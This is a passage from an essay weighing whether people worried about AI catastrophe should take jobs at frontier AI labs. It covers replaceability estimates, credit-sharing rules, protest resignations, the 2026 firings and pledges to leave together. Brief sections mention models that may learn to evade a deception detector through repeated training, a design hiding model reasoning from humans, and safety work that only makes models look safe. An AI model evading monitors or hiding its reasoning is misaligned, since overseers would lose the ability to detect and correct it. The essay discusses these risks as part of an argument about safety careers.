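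80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at frontier labs as signs that the labs are short of talent. That would make f lower than many applicants assume, which strengthens the case against harmful work and for useful work. If f is 0.4, the engineer's result falls from −3.8 to −7.4, even if the displaced person does neutral work. If f is 0.2 for the safety researcher, accepting is worth +2.4 instead of +1.5.

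High pay is ambiguous evidence, though. It may lead many more people to train for the work, which raises f over time. A lab may also pay a lot because an excellent engineer is worth much more to it than a good one. In that case the lab could fill the post easily, but the gap between x and y would be large.

An applicant can ask the lab what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours suggested in its 2015 post. She should allow for recruiters' habit of telling candidates they are irreplaceable. She could also ask how long the position has been open and whether the lab has hired for similar positions recently.

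80,000 Hours' guide to the labs concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. The engineer in the example can ignore it, because accepting does harm whatever the chance f that the lab would otherwise fill the job. But it matters for the safety researcher with an alternative worth 4. Her accepting is worth 1 − 3f, so she should take the job only if f is below one third.

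### Three ways to count one person's part

The formula measures the difference one person makes, holding fixed what everyone else would have decided. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a problem with this approach. When many people act together, the result can be bad even though each of them can truthfully say it would have happened anyway. If an act is wrong only when it makes a difference, then none of them seems to have acted wrongly.

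Suppose three people have offers from a project that would do 12 points of harm. To succeed, it needs Ana, whose skills nobody else has, and one engineer, who could be either Ben or Cara. Ben expects Ana and Cara to accept. If he joins too, he will donate enough of his salary to do 1 point of good.

Ben should join if we judge his choice by his **marginal difference**. The project will succeed with or without him, and the donation is a gain. But Cara could say the same about Ben, and if both had refused, there would have been no harm.

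A rule of **shared credit** divides the result among everyone involved. The best-known version is the Shapley value, in which people join one at a time and each person's share is the fraction of possible orders in which they complete the team. Ana, Ben and Cara could join in six orders. Ana completes the team in four of them, and Ben and Cara in one each. Ana's share is therefore four sixths of the harm, or 8 points, and Ben and Cara get 2 points each. Ben's share of the harm outweighs his donation, so he should refuse.

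Ben could also choose as if he were deciding **for everyone who reasons as he does**. Some decision theorists would apply this rule to the race between labs. If Cara reasons as he does, he is comparing a world in which both join with one in which neither does. If she will join whatever he does, like the labs that Carlsmith expects to race whatever others do, this rule gives the same answer as marginal difference.

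| Rule | Ben's result if he joins | What he should do |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal difference | +1 | Join |
| Shared credit | −2 + 1 = −1 | Refuse |
| Choosing for both, if Cara reasons as he does | −12 + 2 = −10 | Refuse |
| Choosing for both, if Cara will accept regardless | +1 | Join |

Shared credit is a bad guide when a useful project already has enough people. Suppose the project would do 12 points of good instead of harm, Ana and Cara have already joined, and Ben could do 1 point of good elsewhere. Ben would get 2 points of shared credit for joining, so if he followed the rule he would join a team that doesn't need him, and the good he could have done elsewhere would be lost. The rule is more useful for dividing praise, blame or prize money afterwards than for choosing a job.

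Glover's principle of divisibility is narrower, because he applied it only to harm that builds up by degrees, like the bandits' theft. When there is a sharp threshold, as in an election, he accepted that a single vote may make no difference to the result. Ben's project has a sharp threshold, so on Glover's view the case against joining would have to come from side effects, such as the encouragement Ben gives others.

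Choosing for everyone who reasons alike matters most in a small community, such as people who worry about AI catastrophe, who often read the same essays and ask the same friends for advice. Suppose 100 of them have offers like the engineer's. If one refuses, the lab has an 80 percent chance of filling the post. If all 100 refuse, it may run short of good candidates and fill only 40 posts. Then f is 0.4, and each acceptance does 7.4 points of harm instead of 3.8.

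For safety researchers, the same reasoning favours accepting. If a joint refusal would reduce f from 0.5 to 0.2, accepting is worth +0.4 rather than −0.5 for the researcher whose alternative is worth 4. The replacements would probably also be worse, since the lab would have lost all its best candidates at once. Also, 100 people can't all take the same excellent job outside the labs, so their alternatives would be worth less on average. Karnofsky's thought experiment about a mass withdrawal from AI companies was a test of this kind.

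Marginal difference, with an honest estimate of f, is the best starting point for an individual decision. An applicant should also consider the group's choice if she has real evidence that others will decide as she does. She can't assume that everyone who might take the job will do so, because many of them don't share her worries.

### Can it be right to work for a harmful lab?

Some critics argue that nobody should work for an institution that does more harm than good. In a footnote, Carlsmith says the main consequentialist reason for this is that an employee will, to a first approximation, strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. This is a sensible assumption about a lab's recruiters, accountants and salespeople, whose work is probably harmful if the lab is.

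But an employee's own work can have the opposite effect from the lab as a whole, so Carlsmith doesn't treat Anthropic's overall effect as decisive. The formula for one job doesn't include that overall effect either. Carlsmith names Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez as people whose safety work at Anthropic seems right to him, and says he knows others who do good inside institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic.

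Schindler's case shows that the rule has exceptions, but it offers little support to most lab employees. He ran his factories, so he could make them inefficient, and he knew whose lives he was saving. An employee usually has far less control over what a lab does, and can only guess how many lives her work will save.

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* accepts that Schindler acted well in an emergency, but advises against nearly all jobs whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even when the benefits seem greater. One reason is that people who think they have found an unusually large benefit have probably overestimated it, especially if they stand to gain money or status. If the safety researcher with an alternative worth 2 points has made this mistake, and her work at the lab is worth 3.5 points instead of 5, accepting the job has no net benefit.

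According to the article, it also matters whether the people harmed have consented and whether the harm is a means to the benefit or only a side effect. The article suggests that benefits about 100 times larger than the harm may outweigh these concerns, though some moral views would require a ratio of 10 and others 1,000. If the benefits exceed the harm by less than that, it advises against taking a job when those harmed haven't consented. Nobody has obtained eight billion people's consent to the risk of extinction, so an engineer who expects her donations to do twice as much good as her work does harm would fail this test. A security specialist whose work doesn't make AI more dangerous has much less to justify.

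A safety researcher may still be complicit in what the lab does. Part of this worry is about consequences, which should be counted in x. Her reputation may reassure regulators or help the lab recruit, and her research may make its products easier to sell. Carlsmith worried that people would take his move to Anthropic as an endorsement of the company, and he described his disagreements with it partly to prevent that.

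The rest of the objection remains even if her presence does more good than harm. In its 2015 post, 80,000 Hours gave the example that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it would still be wrong to shoot the victim first, though the victim would die either way. Glover discussed a similar idea, the Solzhenitsyn principle, named after the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can at least refuse to take part in a lie, even if the lie comes to rule the world.

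Glover was unconvinced by this objection. He thought a person who refuses to do the lesser evil may protect her own moral purity while leaving other people worse off. He also suggested that we confuse judging people with judging acts, since we can admire the honesty or courage of someone who refuses and still think the refusal was a mistake. This utilitarian answer won't satisfy everyone. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers cited by 80,000 Hours, fewer than a quarter accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only results matter, so the objection should get some weight.

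How much the counterfactual should count depends on how closely the work is tied to the harm. An engineer who trains the next model is helping to do what she considers wrong, and it is a poor excuse that someone else would probably do it, even if that's true. A researcher who tests that model for dangerous abilities is in a different position, unless the lab uses her tests mainly to justify a release it had already decided on. If her best estimate of the benefit is only 1.5 points, based on guesses about her own talent and her replacement's, she could reasonably decide not to take part. Turning the job down would be harder to defend if she had good evidence that the lab would otherwise leave the work undone.

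## Which jobs help, and when is leaving better?

Jobs at the same lab differ greatly in what they add to safety and to speed.

| Kind of work | What it adds to safety | What it adds to speed | What the verdict mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Little, apart from some influence on colleagues | A great deal | Whether this lab's lead makes the world safer |
| Safety research | Better control of models, and evidence of danger | Some, because a controllable model is a better product | Whether the work fixes problems or hides them |
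| Security | Protection against theft and sabotage | Little | Whether other labs are protected too |
| Policy | Better company rules and better laws | Little, unless it weakens regulation | Whether staff can go against their employer's interests |
| Support, such as sales and recruitment | Little | Some, by bringing in money and people | Whether the lab as a whole does good |

80,000 Hours advises against most lab jobs but allows for exceptions, even among support jobs, such as an operations role that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company. It guesses that securing powerful systems is useful no matter how responsible the company is. Policy jobs are harder to judge. Lab staff contributed to the US executive order on AI, but they were also helping to write rules for their own employer. Wiblin complained that Anthropic promoted its draft federal bill privately, which made it very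 hard for its own staff to object.

An engineer can no longer assume that work done after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, is safer than training larger models. When 80,000 Hours gave its advice, it thought that training larger models sped up AI the most and that later work was less likely to contribute directly. But most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining.

The 2024 revision of the guide says several senior safety staff left OpenAI that spring, after the company reportedly failed to give their team the computing power it had promised. It also says there are now many more good places to work on AI risk outside the labs, including government institutes and non-profits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

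The organisation's tone on protest has also changed. The guide mentions internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignation, but warns that in many cases they would make no difference or could backfire. In late 2026, Wiblin used its podcast to ask lab employees to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak out. He called the record of such pressure "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort behind it. He was much more confident than the guide about what employees can achieve, though this was one presenter's argument and not a new edition of the guide.

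### Safety research inside a lab

Labs attract safety researchers mainly because they offer access to the strongest models and enough computing power to study them. In a 2026 forum debate, one participant said the experiments he found most exciting would each cost tens of millions of dollars on rented chips. He asked who else would give 100 research teams $100 million each. The total, $10 billion, is 100 times another forum writer's rough figure for all spending on AI safety.

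Plenty of useful research is much cheaper. The head of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, defends some safety work at the labs. But he named METR and two similar organisations, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, among the best places for most researchers who run experiments on AI. Access to a lab's resources is therefore a strong reason to work there only for someone whose project needs them.

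However, a lab will use whatever it learns. Research on how a network works internally could reveal ways to make it more efficient, and a lab can put a new control method straight into its next product. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says that people disagree sharply about which research does. One commenter pointed out that if a safety technique also makes AI better at doing research, capabilities teams will gladly fund it anyway, so a worried researcher adds less by working on it.

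A job can also change what a person believes. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees may come to take the danger less seriously simply because of the people around them. A former OpenAI researcher described a vague fear of speaking publicly while he worked there. Even during a period when he hardly minded whether he left, he was afraid of annoying people enough to be fired. He suggested looking for things to say that a company could not justly fire anyone for. If it fired someone anyway, the public would learn something about its leaders.

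Money adds to the pressure. Labs pay partly in shares, often on terms that reward people for staying, and until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing staff promise not to criticise it. Shares also give employees a reason to oppose a pause. Someone with $5 million in shares would lose $2 million if a pause cut the shares' value by 40 percent. A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* proposed paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value if the lab stopped capabilities work. An applicant can partly protect herself by keeping savings and friends outside the company, as 80,000 Hours advises, and by deciding before she starts what would make her leave.

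The most serious charge is that some safety work only makes models look safe. One critic believes that the improvements between Microsoft's erratic chatbot Sydney and the final GPT-4 were superficial, and that AI companies would have had to stop selling such systems if alignment researchers had refused to keep patching them. Another participant replied that the companies would have found less responsible people to do it.

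The critic offered xAI as a test, because it has few alignment researchers and its chatbot, Grok, has repeatedly embarrassed the company. The comparison is poor because Elon Musk has interfered in Grok's training himself, and xAI entered the market late with a model that wasn't the best. Its troubles don't show that a leading company would have lost its customers.

A researcher can still ask what would happen to her work if it produced bad news. Records of everything a model does would be useful whether the model behaved well or badly, as long as a regulator could read them and the lab couldn't delete or alter them. So would access for outside assessors, if the lab didn't choose what they saw. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is easier to make useless. If a lab finds signs of deception and then tries ten kinds of further training until its detector no longer picks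 them up, it may only have taught the model to evade the detector. A researcher whose job has become producing good safety scores while her managers ignore real warning signs should leave and, if she legally can, tell someone outside the lab.

### What does a hundredth of a point cost?

A defender of lab work replied to the writer who tells software engineers never to work at frontier labs by trying to measure the benefit. Suppose the labs have a 20 percent chance of building a superintelligence that does what people intend. The defender argued that raising this to 20.01 percent would be an incredible accomplishment for one person. A critic responded that the new employee might also bring superintelligence forward, leaving researchers at non-profits less time to solve the problem. Suppose those researchers would succeed with 80 percent probability if they had enough time. The critic said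 joining a lab would do net harm if it reduced their odds by at least 0.0025 percent.

Neither of them said whether these percentages were absolute or relative. The increase from 20 to 20.01 percent is 0.01 percentage points, so one might expect the break-even loss for the outsiders to be 0.01 points as well, four times the critic's figure. But the critic's figure is correct in percentage points if success by either group is enough and the two succeed or fail independently. The lab's gain then matters only in the 20 percent of cases where the outsiders fail, while the outsiders' loss matters in the 80 percent of cases where the lab fails:

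0.20 × 0.01 = 0.80 × 0.0025 = 0.002 percentage points

The figure also works if both percentages are relative, but then the lab's odds rise only to 20.002 percent, which isn't what the defender proposed. The absolute reading fits both sides better.

On that reading, the newcomer lowers the world's chance of failure by 0.002 percentage points, which amounts to 160,000 expected lives if failure means extinction. This is close to the 200,000 lives per person in the earlier example, where 200 safety researchers together cut the race risk by half a percentage point.

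The harm from speeding up AI is easier to judge in hours. If the outsiders would need 20 years of steady progress to reach 80 percent, they gain 4 points a year, so they would lose 0.0025 points if superintelligence arrived about five and a half hours sooner. An average capabilities engineer in the earlier example brought dangerous AI forward by a little over two hours. A safety researcher who helps capabilities half as much would take about one hour from the outsiders, so she should join if she can raise the lab's odds by 0.01 points. Someone who invents a technique that brings AI forward by three days would have to raise the lab's odds by 0.13 points to make up for it.

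These results depend heavily on how much one trusts the outsiders. If they would reach only 20 percent after 20 years, the break-even acceleration is more than three and a half days. The two commenters eventually recognised that they disagreed about something like this. The defender expected successful alignment to resemble ordinary work on training models, which labs are best at, while the critic thought the labs were only pretending to try.

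The calculation also assumes that a lab would use a solution developed elsewhere. Another commenter argued that the lab would need its own alignment researchers who understood the solution. The original poster replied that capabilities staff could follow a complete manual, if one existed. That may be true, but partial and uncertain results would need someone at the lab who wanted to apply them.

### Should worried people build the models?

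People who fear catastrophe object to capabilities work because they think it brings the danger closer. In one forum discussion, the questioner said that anyone doing this work at a big lab must be extremely confused or callous. Others pointed out that some of these employees think the risk is low and the benefits large, but that doesn't justify the work for someone who thinks the risk is high.

Worried people who stay in such jobs often say they influence their colleagues. They also fear what would happen if everyone like them left. Suppose 20 members of a team of 100 are seriously worried about catastrophe. If half of them resign and people without such worries replace them, only 10 remain to question a reckless decision. Those 10 may then find the place harder to bear and leave too. A participant in the discussion called this evaporative cooling, because a liquid cools when its hottest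 molecules escape.

The questioner doubted that employees have much influence, since OpenAI's board members lost their seats after trying to change the company in 2023. The participant replied that board members were badly placed to change a culture because they had other jobs and rarely met the staff, while colleagues see each other every day. But concerned employees may have little effect until there are enough of them. A commenter elsewhere imagined that 3 percent of OpenAI's staff cared about extinction, but that 10 percent would have to care to prevent serious failures. One more worried engineer would then achieve little alone, but would bring the company slightly closer to 10 percent.

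Some people hope that working at a lab will let them warn the world if something goes badly wrong. The writer who opposes lab work doubts this for three reasons. Labs will probably share their most sensitive information only with senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, and may wait too long for the right moment. And there may never be a single piece of evidence that convinces outsiders. The forum questioner, who had been a whistleblower at News Corp, added that whistleblowing was extremely hard and that he expected few people to manage it. These are good objections to taking a junior job for this purpose, but they apply less strongly to a senior researcher who already sees the evidence.

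Others plan to gain skills at a lab now and do safety work later. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one more person hardly speeds up capabilities, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. But if progress is proportional to the number of researchers, one extra person working for a year brings AI forward by about an hour and a half, which adds 32,000 expected deaths at the baseline rate. Someone good enough for a frontier lab probably contributes more than the average conference author. The later safety work would have to be very good to make up for this, and many people who take the job with this plan will find reasons to stay.

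80,000 Hours says that influencing a lab's culture should be a bonus, not a main reason for joining, which seems right. Capabilities work is a bad choice for most people who think the danger is large. The exceptions are people senior enough to change what a lab builds, and those with good reason to believe their lab's success makes everyone safer.

### Should safety staff leave so that failures show?

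After the attack on Hugging Face, the argument that safety researchers should leave the labs became popular. On this view, their work prevents small disasters, but people may need to see some of these before they will support a pause. Leaving would let AI fail visibly while it is still too weak to kill everyone. People in this debate call such failures warning shots.

The head of MATS replied to this argument, disclosing that many of his graduates go to frontier labs, which gives him an obvious incentive to reject it. He argued that labs with weak safety practices will cause warning shots anyway, that the next one might kill people, and that it is morally doubtful to let this happen for the greater good. He also wanted to keep today's models usable for safety research and to continue training researchers, because a pause would need both.

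A member of OpenAI's alignment team, who also declared a bias, supported him. They distrust all plans to make the present worse so that the future will be better, because people who try this usually only make the present worse. Another commenter thought that a failure at a careless company would teach the public little. If Grok had caused the Hugging Face incident, they argued, people might have blamed xAI and ignored the wider danger. Someone else disagreed, because Chernobyl damaged the reputation of nuclear operators everywhere, including much safer ones.

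The best replies on the other side distinguished causing harm from declining to prevent it. Nobody in the discussion proposed sabotaging a model. A researcher who changes jobs leaves many harms unprevented, as does everyone who chooses one good cause over another. One commenter added that it can be right not to soften the results of recklessness if softening them lets the reckless escape punishment. Another objected that a pause is for society to decide what future it wants, as well as for safety research.

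Some illustrative numbers show how much a warning shot would have to achieve. Suppose the departure of all the safety staff raised the chance of a serious but survivable failure by 20 percentage points, and that such a failure raised the chance of a coordinated halt by 5 points. With a halt cutting the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 10 percent, the benefit is:

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

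If their departure also lost the baseline's half-point reduction in race risk, it would add about 0.48 points of risk when the chance of a halt is 5 percent. Leaving would then do more harm than good unless a failure raised the chance of a halt by about 12 points. When the chance of a halt is already 30 percent, the required increase is about 9 points, and politicians would also be more ready to react. These figures don't count the victims of the failure itself.

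However, if the staff's work mostly hid problems, their leaving would do little harm and the argument would succeed. The argument therefore works much better against superficial safety work than against all safety work. The Hugging Face attack also happened while OpenAI employed many safety researchers, which suggests that the world will get warnings whether or not they resign.

### What the resignations of 2026 did

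Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had the most visible aftermath. In interviews for the Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a dozen employees of the leading labs described researchers discussing his posts in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six said some staff were now urging executives to pause. That same week, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing.

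Much of this might have happened without Coxon. Nine interviewees said staff at several labs had already met after the July attack to discuss what to do. More than a thousand employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. Amodei may also have been working on his 3,800-word essay before Coxon left. One Anthropic employee told colleagues Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. His resignation probably made the executives speak sooner and made many more people listen, but it probably didn't change the executives' minds by itself.

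He also had help from people who stayed. Nolan points out that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time senior colleagues still at the company publicly confirmed some of what he said. Marks added that more senior Anthropic employees tend to be more worried. An outsider can more easily dismiss one departing engineer as disgruntled than the head of alignment science at the same company. Hubinger and Marks were therefore partly responsible for the effect, and they could not have spoken as current employees if they had quit first.

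Even a small share of the credit would matter more than the work Coxon stopped doing. In the earlier example, one engineer's work added 0.0006 percentage points to the race risk. If Coxon's resignation raised the chance of a coordinated halt by only a tenth of a percentage point, it reduced the overall risk by 0.02 points, more than thirty times as much. But few people who resign can expect this kind of attention, and each new resignation is less surprising.

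David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, left the company that autumn. He began his essay in *The Atlantic* by admitting that such resignations had become a cliché. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to hire safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science to make sure that models behave well when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

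Robinson's complaint is useful because outsiders can check some of it. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He is also much less worried about human extinction than Coxon, so he may persuade people who find talk of it absurd. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training when it needs to. It had already promised or begun much of this, so there is little sign so far that his resignation changed its plans.

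The clearest success was a narrow one in 2024, when public outcry made OpenAI drop its non-disparagement agreements. The demand was specific and easy to meet, and anyone could see whether OpenAI had met it. The safety researchers who resigned that spring had less success with their main concern, since OpenAI responded by dissolving their team. A person who resigns in protest will probably achieve more with evidence and a precise demand than with a general warning that many others have already given.

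### Arguing from inside

Employees who stay can put pressure on a company for months, whereas a resignation usually gets attention for a few days. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also claim they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

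OpenAI instead said that its positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Executives were also responding to public hostility and to the growing certainty that some regulation would pass. The staff's account is more convincing for Brockman's donation, which they had criticised directly, than for the bills. But staff do have power, because the best researchers are very scarce. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep these researchers.

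Employees can speak more freely inside a company than on its behalf. In an earlier forum debate, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that he avoided some subjects in interviews because a company will stop giving media permission to people who embarrass it. He thought this was a reasonable concession for influence on technical decisions made by others in the company. His opponent replied that politicians look to these researchers for signs of danger, so the researchers' cheerful interviews mislead the public. He thought safety staff should leave a lab that won't let them say in passing that the race is reckless, and give that as their reason.

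The researcher doubted that even 50 lab employees would publicly ask for everyone, including their own company, to be shut down. The 2026 letter made a milder demand, so it didn't prove him wrong, but the number of signatures suggests that staff had become much more willing to speak publicly. After Coxon resigned, Mikita Balesni of OpenAI posted that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

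On 1 October, OpenAI fired both of them and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The investigation reportedly followed an article about a design for Astra that makes the model's reasoning harder for humans to see. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their messages.

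The three safety researchers OpenAI fired deny breaking any rules. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can be monitored, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said there had been a larger breach than the three described, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

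OpenAI hasn't explained what the larger breach was, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Wiblin found the original reasons weak and suspected they were a pretext. A lab needs to protect its designs, since leaked methods would help its rivals build stronger models. But the three were helping outsiders check a lab and keeping AI's reasoning visible, which is some of the most useful work by this section's standards. Colleagues who want to do the same now have to consider that OpenAI may inspect their phones. Dissent from inside is most dangerous when it depends on confidential information, which is often what outsiders most need, and safest when it concerns the company's public positions.

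### A pledge to leave together

An employee who resigns alone gives up her influence and may achieve nothing. Staff can avoid this by signing a conditional pledge to leave together if enough others sign and their companies refuse a stated demand. If too few people sign, nobody has to leave.

A conditional pledge suits people who are willing to stop only if others will. In the earlier forum debate, a capabilities researcher at Anthropic said that a worldwide moratorium of a few decades would be much better than the current course. He still thought his work was probably good on balance, because he wanted Anthropic to have more influence. He would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs thought as he did, but he believed they didn't. Every lab may have similar people who keep working because they guess that too few others share their view, and a pledge would let them find out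 whether they are right.

In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. They wrote that the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as The News' *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions* reports. But Google and OpenAI both later agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI for "any lawful use", as Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports, and a company loses little by signing such a contract if its employees only write letters.

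A threat to leave can be far more powerful. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was soon reinstated. This is the most successful threat of its kind so far, and it protected a chief executive from his own board. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that capabilities staff could use the same threat against a pause, and that those who left a paused lab would speed up its rivals. A pledge should therefore cover several labs and commit signatories not to join another lab.

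Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes how staff might organise this. American law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. Those conditions could include whistleblower protections, the staffing of safety teams, and AI that automates the researchers' own jobs. Employees could strike over other dangers, but the company could legally fire them for it. Agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. If OpenAI's managers said they had to adopt a dangerous design because Anthropic would otherwise use it first, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff to refuse it too.

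The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps employees who want to organise, and Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise in May 2026, largely over military uses of AI. But employees may not have bargaining power for long. Lovely argues that researchers will lose it as AI learns to do their work, and one forum writer thought threats to leave would be worthless within 3 to 24 months.

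The value of a pledge depends greatly on whether a halt is feasible. Suppose safety researchers at the leading labs pledge to leave unless their companies support a verified halt, and this raises the chance that the American government stops its own developers by 5 percentage points on average. A halt also needs China's agreement and working inspections, so the pledge is worth more when those steps are likely. Suppose too that there is a one in three chance that the companies refuse and the researchers have to leave, losing the baseline's half-point reduction in race risk. With the two earlier estimates of the chance of a halt, the results are:

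| | Pessimistic estimate | Fairly optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt without the pledge | 4.8 percent | 29.6 percent |
| Increase in that chance from the pledge | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Benefit from the more likely halt | +0.16 points | +0.46 points |
| Expected cost of a failed walkout | −0.16 points | −0.12 points |
| Total effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe | About zero | +0.34 points |

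The pledge puts useful safety work at risk for a small gain when a halt is unlikely. But if a halt is feasible, it does more good than the whole baseline lab, which adds 0.28 points.

Capabilities staff are better placed than safety researchers to make the threat, because they would have less to lose. If they walked out and stayed out of the industry, AI would advance more slowly even if their companies refused the demand. Their departure would also hurt the companies most. A safety researcher could sign a pledge that lets her stay until the capabilities staff have left, and then decide whether her lab still has anything dangerous enough to need her.
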